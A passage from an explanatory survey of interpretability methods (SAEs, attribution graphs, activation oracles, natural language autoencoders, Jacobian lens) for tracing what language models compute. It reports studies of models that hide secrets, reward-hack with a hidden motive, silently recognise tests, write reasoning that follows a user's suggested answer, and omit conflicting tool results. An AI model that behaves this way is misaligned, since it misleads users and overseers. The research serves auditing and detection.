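Anthropic still uses SAEs in this exploratory way. According to its *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers usually start from transcripts of worrying behaviour and look for important features active in them, such as distress or awareness of being tested. They can then use such a feature as a probe to monitor other transcripts.

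When an SAE is used this way, a feature is useful if it helps researchers find the right explanation, provided that they then test that explanation by other means. The SAE doesn't need to find a single correct list of the model's concepts. The results give much weaker support for using SAEs to prove that a concept is absent, because its feature may have been absorbed, split or lost in the reconstruction.

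### Splitting the weights instead

An SAE describes what a model's activations contain, which partly reflects the text that went in, and says little directly about what the model does with it. Parameter decomposition splits up the weights instead. In 2025 Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed writing a network's weights as a sum of components:

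*W* = *P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*ₙ

The components have to add up to the original weights. Each should be simple, and as few as possible should be needed on any one input. The simplest kind responds to one direction in its input and produces one direction in its output. For example, the matrix that turns (1, 0) into (2, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 3) is the sum of two such components, one for each input direction. On the input (1, 0), the second component outputs zero, so a researcher can delete it without changing the result.

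Any matrix can be split into simple components in infinitely many ways, so the method has to find a split in which most components are unused on most inputs. It estimates which components matter on each input, runs the network with only those, and adjusts the components until the output matches the original network's. Stochastic parameter decomposition, a successor from later in 2025, learns to predict how much each component matters and weakens the supposedly unimportant ones by random amounts. If the output changes, the prediction was wrong, and training corrects it.

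This makes the training test whether the network still works when it runs on only the parts that the explanation mentions, which an SAE's loss does not test. In the small network from the superposition experiments, the first method recovered a separate component for each made-up feature. The researchers knew the right answer because they had chosen the features. They have no such answer for a language model, which also has billions of weights.

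## Tracing an answer step by step with attribution graphs

An SAE can show that a model's activations contain "Dallas" at one layer and "Texas" at a later one, but it can't show whether the first led to the second, mainly because of the MLP layers in between. An SAE feature usually combines many neurons, and each neuron applies its own nonlinear function, so one feature's effect on another depends on everything else in the text. In 2024 Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed the transcoder to get around this problem.

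### Transcoders

Like an SAE, a transcoder has an encoder and a decoder. An SAE is trained to reconstruct its input activations, while a transcoder is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so it can replace the layer. Each feature writes to the residual stream in a fixed direction, and later features read from it along their own fixed directions. The dot product of these directions therefore gives the direct connection between two features, with no neurons in between.

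Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but can add to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. If *f*ₖ is the list of feature strengths at layer *k*, the estimated output of the third MLP layer is

*ŷ*₃ = *D*₁₃*f*₁ + *D*₂₃*f*₂ + *D*₃₃*f*₃

where *D*₁₃ holds the directions that layer-1 features write to layer 3, and so on. Training works much as it does for an SAE, but it reduces the reconstruction error at all layers together.

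This design shortens the chains a researcher has to follow. Models often strengthen the same concept over several layers, and separate transcoders need a new feature for it in each layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders gave a path of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, while the cross-layer version needed only features in layer 1. For one capital-city analogy, the average path from prompt to answer was 3.7 steps with separate transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer one.

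### Building the graph

An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt. To build one, researchers first replace every MLP layer with transcoder features. This alone is too inaccurate, because small errors grow from layer to layer. The best replacement for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts where the original was correct but not very confident.

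Ameisen and colleagues therefore make two corrections for each prompt. They measure the difference between each MLP layer's true output and the transcoder's estimate, and add it as an error term. They also fix the attention patterns (the fractions that determine where each head copies from) and the normalisation scales at their values from the original run. The corrected model reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly. This match isn't evidence that the explanation is right, because the error terms would make up any difference even if the features were meaningless.

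With the attention patterns and scales fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is

influence = strength of the source × weight from source to target

The weight is a sum of dot products between the direction the source writes and the direction the target reads. The sum covers every layer the source writes to before the target and every path the signal takes through attention heads.

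Suppose a "Dallas" feature has a strength of 2 and writes the direction (1, 0.5). A head that puts 0.9 of its attention on "Dallas" copies this direction to the final token, scaled to (0.9, 0.45). If a "Texas" feature there reads along (1, 2), the weight between the two features is 0.9 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.8, and the influence of "Dallas" on "Texas" is 2 × 1.8 = 3.6. If other features contribute 0.9 and the error terms contribute −0.5, the total is 4.0. The "Texas" feature has this strength if the total exceeds its threshold.

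Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections, so the algorithm then prunes the graph. It ignores the signs of the influences and calculates each one as a share of its target's total input. To find a feature's total influence on the answer, it multiplies the shares along each path from the feature to the answer and adds up the results. If "Dallas" provides half the input to "Texas", and "Texas" provides 40% of the input to "Austin", that path counts for 20%. Removing the features with the least total influence typically shrinks the graph to a tenth of its size and loses about 20% of the behaviour it explained.

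Researchers then label the remaining features and group those that play the same role. In a prompt about the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "digital" in different contexts. Only the initial D mattered for completing the acronym, so the researchers treated all three as one.

The graph describes the replacement model, which may work differently from the original. The last step is therefore to suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and check whether the later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

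### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku could have memorised a similar sentence or worked out the state first.

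The graph contained two main paths. On one, features for the word "capital" activated features that make the model name a capital of some kind. On the other, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features. The two paths met at a group of "say Austin" features, and each also raised the logit for "Austin" directly. An apparently weaker connection ran directly from "Dallas" to "say Austin", skipping Texas, so Haiku seems to have used both the two-step route and a memorised shortcut at the same time.

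To test the graph, the researchers finalized their labels and groups, then suppressed one group at a time by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal strength. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

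To change "Austin" to "Sacramento", the researchers first needed to find features for California. They built a second graph from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and found "California" features where the "Texas" features had been. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" group and activated the "California" group. Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

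The changed answers are better evidence for the graph than the changes in other features. The intervention holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects on features before that layer match the graph automatically. The swap shows that the "Texas" features can determine the answer, but not how much the model normally relies on them rather than on the shortcut.

### Rhymes, sums and a made-up cosine

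Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme before writing the line, though they had expected it to look for one only at the end. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, Haiku ended the line with "habit", while the same kind of intervention at other tokens had no effect. In 25 other poems, they activated features for a word of their choice, and the line ended with that word 70% of the time. They found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they studied, either because Haiku doesn't always plan or because the transcoder missed them.

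For 36 + 59, the graph shows how Haiku gets the last digit. One feature responds to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. Suppressing the features for the 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. But suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 that the same logic predicts. The 6-and-9 feature also fires in academic citations. For example, it helps the model predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume.

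In another case, Haiku's written reasoning didn't match its computation. Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, by 5. The user claimed to have worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but the graph showed that it got this figure by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning changed to reach the new one. When the problem used the square root of 0.64 instead of a cosine, Haiku took the square root of 64 whatever answer the user suggested.

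The cosine example doesn't show that the method would catch made-up reasoning nobody suspected, because the researchers already suspected what they would find. The graph also doesn't explain why Haiku attended to the user's answer.

### How much a graph explains

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and the researchers say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic said that understanding a circuit takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words.

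Ameisen and colleagues measure coverage with a replacement score, the share of influence from the prompt to the answer that passes only through features, not error terms. On one example from the 18-layer model, the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with separate transcoders. Completeness is a more lenient measure that gives partial credit for how much of each important feature's input the graph accounts for. It was 0.80 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 with the separate ones.

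These scores don't measure whether the original model takes the same steps. When researchers tested this by removing features, one feature's influence on another in the graph predicted the effect of removing the first fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.72). But when they made the same intervention in the original and replacement models, the effects matched much less closely after several layers.

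The cross-layer design may itself cause mismatches. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested the design on a toy network that computes true-or-false functions through known steps. The transcoder sometimes replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step connections that gave the same output, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. In the Dallas example, the graph would go straight from "Dallas" to "Austin" even though the model had gone through Texas. A missing intermediate step is therefore weak evidence that the model skipped it, while a step confirmed by a swap in the original model is much stronger evidence that the model used it.

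### Open tools and replications

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for building these graphs on models with public weights. The website Neuronpedia lets people build and explore the graphs without their own hardware. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, wrote a separate library, and Goodfire built its own version to study how GPT-2 compares numbers.

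In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues from five organisations reported that these efforts had reproduced many of the original findings. Users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by then. The mechanisms were generally less striking than those in Haiku, because the models were much smaller. Cross-layer transcoders again scored higher, though not dramatically higher, than separate ones, even with the same number of weights. But they need far more memory to train, since each feature has a separate output direction for every later layer.

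Later work has made the method easier to use and extended it. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for training cross-layer transcoders, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies attribution graphs to a version of Gemma 3 that takes images as well as text.

Language models can now do some of the work of interpreting attribution graphs. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe each feature in a graph and sort the descriptions into groups, a job that can take a researcher one to two hours. They tested this on Gemma-2-2B with 100 questions like the Dallas one. The pipeline found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them and cost about five cents per graph. Suppressing that group made the correct answer less likely, and doubling its strength made it more likely.

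They also ran the pipeline on 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia and had another model choose ten graphs for people to check. In one of the two interesting graphs, the text was about a highway that "begins to follow the North", and Gemma predicted "Fork". River features were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and the model's continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River". On arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to show the known structure. *ADAG* (2026) automates the same job for graphs built from neurons and was tested mostly on Llama 3.1 8B.

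### Why a head looked where it did

An attribution graph holds attention patterns fixed, so it shows what each head copied but not why it copied from that token. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph shows only that the name came from the earlier "Sally", not the important step of how the heads found that token.

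Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap. The query and key behind each attention score come from residual streams that an SAE can split into features, so the score splits into one contribution for each pair of features. If the query side has features A and B and the key side has C and D, then, leaving out offsets and errors,

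score = AC + AD + BC + BD

where AC is the contribution of A and C together. For the second "Aunt", the heads that mattered were looking partly for any name and partly for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the keys at "Sally", Haiku stopped repeating the name and suggested common names for aunts instead.

The method also gave an unexpected result when Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow. Some attention heads attended to "banana" when the stated colour suited it, and others did so when it didn't. Haiku didn't seem to recall the banana's colour first and then compare it with the one in the question. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in those heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads appeared to check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

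Kamath and colleagues got these results by using SAEs at every layer instead of transcoders. Influence through the MLP layers was therefore no longer linear, and the influence they measured may apply only very close to the prompt they studied. They also had no automatic way to explain why a head ignored the other positions. The research group OpenMOSS replaces both attention and MLP layers with interpretable features. Neuronpedia offers the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, including the pairs of features behind each attention score. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead look for small groups of directions that produce a high score when the query and key line up along them.

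### What the error terms hide

An error term feeds into later features, but nothing in the graph leads into it, so a path can't be traced back past one. In one test, a user asked Haiku for password-stealing software in scrambled capital letters, and Haiku refused. Ameisen and colleagues couldn't find what had triggered the refusal because almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term. Prompts this unusual are hard for a transcoder because they differ so much from its training text, but safety researchers want to understand prompts like these.

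Better transcoders have reduced the errors only a little. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) limits the total number of active features across all layers instead of giving each layer a fixed number. With 360 active features per token, this raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008.

Researchers can also build the graph from the model's own neurons, which leave no error if they keep all of them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reproduced earlier cross-layer transcoder findings this way. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that the two approaches overlap more than researchers had assumed. Across 13 public transcoders, about half of the active features in late layers closely matched single neurons. The remaining features varied more between training runs.

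Shabalin and Piotrowski also kept only each layer's most active neurons and trained a small correction to their combined output. The resulting model matched the original's predictions more closely than a transcoder-based replacement did, although it reconstructed the activations less well. Transcoders were much better at representing specific two-word phrases. Their strongest feature for a phrase fired on it 76% of the time, while neurons in ordinary models almost never did. Neurons may therefore be a good choice for later layers, with transcoders more useful in early layers or where fine distinctions matter.

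### Long outputs and reasoning models

Each attribution graph explains one token. Current reasoning models write thousands of words before they answer, and each word becomes input for the next. Tracing every token would produce thousands of graphs, and a researcher would still have to work out how they fit together. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's review listed long texts and reasoning models as open problems.

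Researchers have since tried to make the task smaller. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces only selected tokens in the written reasoning and builds a compact graph for each sentence to find places where the text doesn't match the model's computation.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) traces influence between the written steps of a model's reasoning. Its method, AttriCoT, divides the reasoning into units, leaves them out one at a time, and fits linear equations for how the probability of each unit depends on the ones before it. Across four reasoning models and five datasets, the results matched the models' behaviour better than those of competing methods. The first and last steps had an especially large influence. AttriCoT can handle much longer outputs than an attribution graph, but it only connects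 pieces of text and doesn't show the features that led the model from one step to the next.

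## Training models to describe activations in words

With SAE features and attribution graphs, someone still has to work out what each feature means. An activation verbalizer is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language, which researchers can read directly. It is usually a copy of the model under study, called the subject model. Researchers record activations while the subject model processes a prompt, then insert them into the verbalizer at positions that would normally hold words, and the verbalizer writes a description.

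### Patchscopes and LatentQA

Patchscopes, introduced in 2024, translated activations into words without any training. A researcher took the activation at one token, put it into a second prompt such as "The name of the city is", and let a copy of the model finish the sentence. The output can be unreliable because a model's early layers normally work on word embeddings, and an activation from a middle layer is unlike anything they processed in training.

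LatentQA, from the same year, used fine-tuning to reduce this mismatch. As Barez and colleagues describe it, a commercial language model writes a control prompt, which might tell the subject model to act like a pirate, and questions and answers about it. Researchers record the subject model's activations and train a copy of the model to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" from those activations, without seeing the prompt.

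### Activation oracles

Early verbalizers of this kind had narrow training and narrow tests. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained them on a wider mix of tasks and tested them on models with secrets. A prompt to one of their oracles might read "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where each of the first three question marks is a placeholder for one activation. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the subject model's activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

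*h* ← *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖

If *h* is (3, 4), its length is 5. If *v* is (0, 20), scaling it to the same length gives (0, 5), and adding that to *h* gives (3, 9). The scaling lets one oracle read activations from different layers, which typically differ in size.

The training set had about a million examples. In 600,000 of them, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the point the activations came from, a task that requires no hand labelling. Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement was true, and 64,000 came from the LatentQA data. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took about ten hours on one GPU.

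All the training activations came from ordinary models, but the tests used models fine-tuned to hide something that didn't appear in the prompt. In the Taboo test, each of 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever stating it. The oracle named the word correctly 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. When models followed secret instructions written in base64, the oracle recovered them 59% of the time, compared with 52%. It also did best of the white-box methods on a third test, in which models concealed what they had learned about the user's gender. On one of the three tests, however, a black-box method did better by making the model continue a message that began with words like "The secret is".

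The oracle was much less successful with facts about 100 invented people. The researchers fine-tuned models on these people's biographies, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a name. The oracle correctly identified about 14% of details, such as a favourite food, from the open models' activations and 35% from Claude Haiku 3.5's. When asked directly, the open models answered more than 80% of such questions correctly, but their accuracy fell almost to chance on yes-or-no versions. The facts may therefore have been only weakly present in the activations.

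### Natural language autoencoders

Much of an oracle's training depends on questions with known answers, but nobody has a full list of what an activation contains. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids this problem by using one model, the verbalizer, to turn an activation into text and a second, the reconstructor, to turn the text back into an activation. The design resembles an SAE with a few short paragraphs of English in place of the feature strengths. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, and Chalnev independently developed a similar one in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*.

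If *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* the reconstruction, training reduces

loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. If always guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions gave 0.15, the fraction would be 1 − 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.7.

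Both models start as copies of the subject model, and the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. Unmodified copies produced nonsense, so the researchers first fine-tuned both on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. This usually brought the fraction to between 0.3 and 0.4. They then trained the verbalizer with reinforcement learning, which made descriptions more likely if they led to better reconstructions. A penalty for drifting too far from the verbalizer's initial writing style helped keep the text readable. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached fractions of 0.6 to 0.8.

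To test whether the descriptions matched anything that affected behaviour, the researchers returned to the rhyme about the carrot and the rabbit, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. The NLA's description of the activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. About half the time, the second line ended in "mouse" or "house".

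That edit might only have made the word "mouse" more likely. In another test, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained code that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, which made odd answers much more common. This edit didn't give the model an answer to copy, so it is better evidence that the description captured something the model's choice depended on. However, the effect was fragile and didn't seem to reproduce on the public version of the model.

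The team also gave NLAs to an AI auditor investigating a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The model had learned to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the auditor found the motive 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. It could not search the data that had created the motive in either case. Descriptions from an NLA trained on a later layer included individual quirks but not the motive behind them.

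NLAs also suggested that Claude often recognises a test without mentioning it. References to being evaluated appeared in the descriptions for 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but for less than 1% of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't check this against the model's state, so they tested whether the rate of these references changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards awareness of being tested and fell when they steered it away, and rewriting the prompts to look more realistic tended to lower it. Anthropic has since cited NLA descriptions in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models.

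### What a good reconstruction shows

An accurate reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the text could still be wrong about what the activation does. They imagine a description that lists typical words on which the activation appears, such as "sorry", and also claims that the model has decided to break bad news gently. If the reconstructor needs only the list of words, the claim about the model's decision could be false or missing without lowering the score.

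The text could also work as a private code between the two models. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their order and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They then deleted claims one at a time. On average, removing a true claim damaged reconstruction more than removing a false one, but false claims related to the topic also helped. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Such a claim still points the reconstructor towards the right subject. The researchers describe the reconstructor as only a weak check on any single claim. They also tested only claims about the input text, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about claims that describe what the model has decided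 to do.

### Invented details

NLAs often invent details. The description of the carrot poem included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. A reader can catch such errors by checking the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. More training didn't reduce the rate of false claims.

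Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried rewarding accuracy directly. A language model checked each description against the source text, and the reward rose for true claims and fell for false ones. Using this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. A standard NLA had wrongly placed a university's Korean-language event at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the new one mentioned only an "academic event or presentation announcement". Using the reward only for a short final phase made claims substantially more accurate with much less loss of detail. But the judge ignored anything it couldn't check, including claims about the model's inner state, so the reward didn't directly encourage accuracy in the claims that matter most to an auditor.

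Activation oracles also tend to make things up and give vague answers. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that 49.4% of one oracle's answers about a model's reasoning were vague or generic. When the researchers asked which number a model was about to give in an arithmetic problem, the oracle kept answering 10 and 12, even when the answer was −8,369. Oracles aren't trained to express uncertainty, so they can sound just as confident when they are wrong.

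### Answers recovered from the prompt

A verbalizer can also answer correctly by working out what the prompt said and reasoning from that, which researchers call text inversion. The answer then adds nothing to what a reader could learn from the prompt. The simplest check is to give a language model the prompt alone and ask it the same questions. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using factual questions from earlier tests of verbalizers. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64% from the text alone. A LatentQA verbalizer also scored 64%, and Patchscopes scored 38%, so the benchmark couldn't show that either method was getting information beyond what was in the text.

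A stricter check keeps the words the same but changes the model's situation. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* compared complete maths problems with versions that lacked a necessary measurement. It found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in the model's reasoning about both versions. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 pairs, even though only one problem in each pair was solvable.

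NLAs have passed a check of this kind on secret words. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) ran the same text through three Taboo models built from one original, and the NLA gave three different answers, which the text alone can't explain. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) recovered the secret word for most of its Taboo models by describing the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original's.

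The verbalizer may also answer from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues trained a verbalizer on facts about fictional people that the subject model had never learned. It still answered 12–45% of questions correctly, depending on the topic, even though the subject model's activations should not have contained the answers. Researchers can also test for this by running the verbalizer without activations. On topics that Chinese models censor, one verbalizer sometimes revealed more without activations than with them, apparently because its training had weakened the censorship it inherited.

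### Behaviour unlike the training data

The Taboo results show that verbalizers can work on models they weren't trained on, but each of those models had one artificial secret. To test whether verbalizers work more widely, researchers use tasks where they can tell the right answer from the model's behaviour. In one task, Qwen 3 32B changed its answer to match a user's stated preference without saying so. An activation oracle separated these cases from unbiased ones with an AUROC of only 0.60. A simple probe scored 0.77, but the researchers tested it on its own training examples, which inflates its score.

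Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint and tested whether an NLA could reveal which wrong answers the hint had caused. Performance on this task stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps. Performance on two other tasks, identifying a plausible method behind a maths answer and dating a passage of prose, rose and then fell, even though reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that the verbalizer drops information useful to an auditor when other details help reconstruction more. Developers therefore can't use the reconstruction score alone to decide when to stop training.

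Better training data may reduce vagueness and invention. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modest improvements from training on text that the subject model wrote and on tasks that text inversion can't easily solve. It also introduces AObench, a shared set of tests that should make it easier to see whether such gains carry over to new tasks.

### An interpreter nobody has explained

A verbalizer is a large neural network, and its text doesn't show which part of an activation led to which claim. If its text omits a concept, the concept may be absent from the activation, or the verbalizer may have failed to express it. *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes fine-tuned oracles that couldn't name the concept they had been trained on and were usually confident in their wrong answers. The original oracle could name the concept, and a linear probe could find it inside the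 failing one. Disabling some of the failing oracle's middle and late layers restored its ability to name the concept.

Comparing oracles and probing their activations worked well here because the researchers knew which concept to look for. An auditor who doesn't know what is missing can't do the same. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a related concern that a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, may be unable to describe the trigger even when other interpretability methods can detect it.

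### A description without the steps

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles give up mechanistic understanding for a simpler interface, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the NLA verbalizer "fundamentally a black box, non-mechanistic method". Neither method is mechanistic by the stricter definitions of the field, because a description that mentions Texas doesn't show how the model got from Dallas to Texas, or whether it used Texas to reach Austin. Steering with an edited description adds evidence of cause and effect, but only for one point in the computation.

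The NLA team's work shows how the two kinds of method can be used together. In one test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code execution tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and ignored the tool's result. An attribution graph then showed how this happened. Features for an answer ending in 91 were already active while the model processed the problem, and they outweighed the features for the tool's result. In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly referred to a Russian-speaking user, which led researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

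Both descriptions led to something the researchers could check by other means. Šekrst and Geld object that such checks are least available for what NLAs are meant to uncover, such as a hidden goal or a belief about being tested. Steering may show that an internal state affects what the model does, but steering a state that represents only that a prompt looks artificial could have the same effect as steering a belief that the prompt is a test.

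## What a model is ready to say: the logit lens and the Jacobian lens

A verbalizer takes hours to train and can produce made-up details. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no training because it reuses the model's own output step to turn activations into words.

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the model, as if the remaining layers didn't exist. If *h* is the list of activations there and *U* is the unembedding matrix, then

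logit lens = softmax(*U* · norm(*h*))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling. This gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, and researchers read the top few. On the John-and-Mary prompt, they could look for the layer at which "Mary" first moves ahead of "John".

The logit lens works well in late layers, where most of the final sum is already in the residual stream. It can mislead in earlier layers, because training fits the unembedding matrix only to the last layer's output. A middle layer may store "Mary" along a different direction, which later layers convert. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) calls this "representational drift" and reports that in GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21. A model may therefore have computed something relevant at an early layer even if the lens outputs nonsense there.

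The tuned lens fits a correction at each layer to make the readout match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This can hide intermediate steps, as Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. When a Claude model answered a question by going from Mars to its colour, the tuned lens showed "red" from a little over a third of the way through the model, with "Mars" further down the list. A researcher reading only the top word would have missed the step that led to the answer.

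### Averaging the effect of small changes

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published their own correction, the Jacobian lens (or J-lens), in July 2026. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Here the inputs are the activations *h* at one layer, and the outputs are the activations *z* at the end of the model.

A Jacobian from a single prompt partly reflects what the model happened to be doing with a concept on that prompt. To isolate the general tendency to say a word, the researchers averaged over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each:

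*J* = average of ∂*z* / ∂*h*

The average includes effects on every later position in the passage, so it covers words the model might say further on as well as the next one. The lens is then

Jacobian lens = softmax(*U* · norm(*Jh*))

The logit lens is the special case in which *J* leaves *h* unchanged.

Suppose the stream had only two activations. A middle layer stores the concept "spider" along (0, 1), and later layers move it to (1, 0), the direction the model uses to score the word "spider". Raising the second middle-layer activation by 1 might raise the first final activation by 1.5 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, an average of 1, and leave the second final activation unchanged. If the middle-layer activations are (0, 3), the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0 because it applies the final direction, (1, 0), to them directly. The Jacobian lens first converts (0, 3) to (3, 0), which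 gives a score of 3.

The Jacobian lens gives every token a direction at each layer that, on average, most pushes the model towards saying that token. In the example, the direction for "spider" is (0, 1). Researchers can use these J-lens vectors to read activations or steer the model. The "J-space" consists of everything that can be formed by combining a small number of these vectors, usually no more than 25.

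In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readouts were mostly noise in the first third of the layers and switched to the model's next word in the last few. The researchers tested the layers in between on six kinds of prompt with a known hidden step. The J-lens recovered that step more reliably than the other two lenses on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two, including questions with two factual steps. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next word, but Gurnee and colleagues don't consider this a defect because they wanted to see what comes before the answer.

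### Naming a chosen item

In one experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "Soccer" was prominent in the J-lens. When they removed the "Soccer" vector from the stream and added an equal amount of the "Rugby" vector, the model named rugby.

This result follows partly from the method, which selects directions for their effect on the model's words. The researchers asked whether other directions that represent the same concept would work equally well. They recorded the activations for prompts such as "Tell me about soccer" and subtracted the average for other concepts to get a concept vector. They then split this vector into a J-space part, which was the closest approximation that 16 J-lens vectors could build, and a remainder. The J-space part held a median of only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance.

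Swapping along the J-space part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping along the remainder did so in 5% of trials, and in none when the researchers kept the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers. They scaled both parts to the same size, so the experiment compares the directions, not the amounts the model normally uses. Even so, a probe trained to detect the concept could rely mostly on the other 93% and so detect something that has little effect on what the model reports.

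### Reporting an inserted concept

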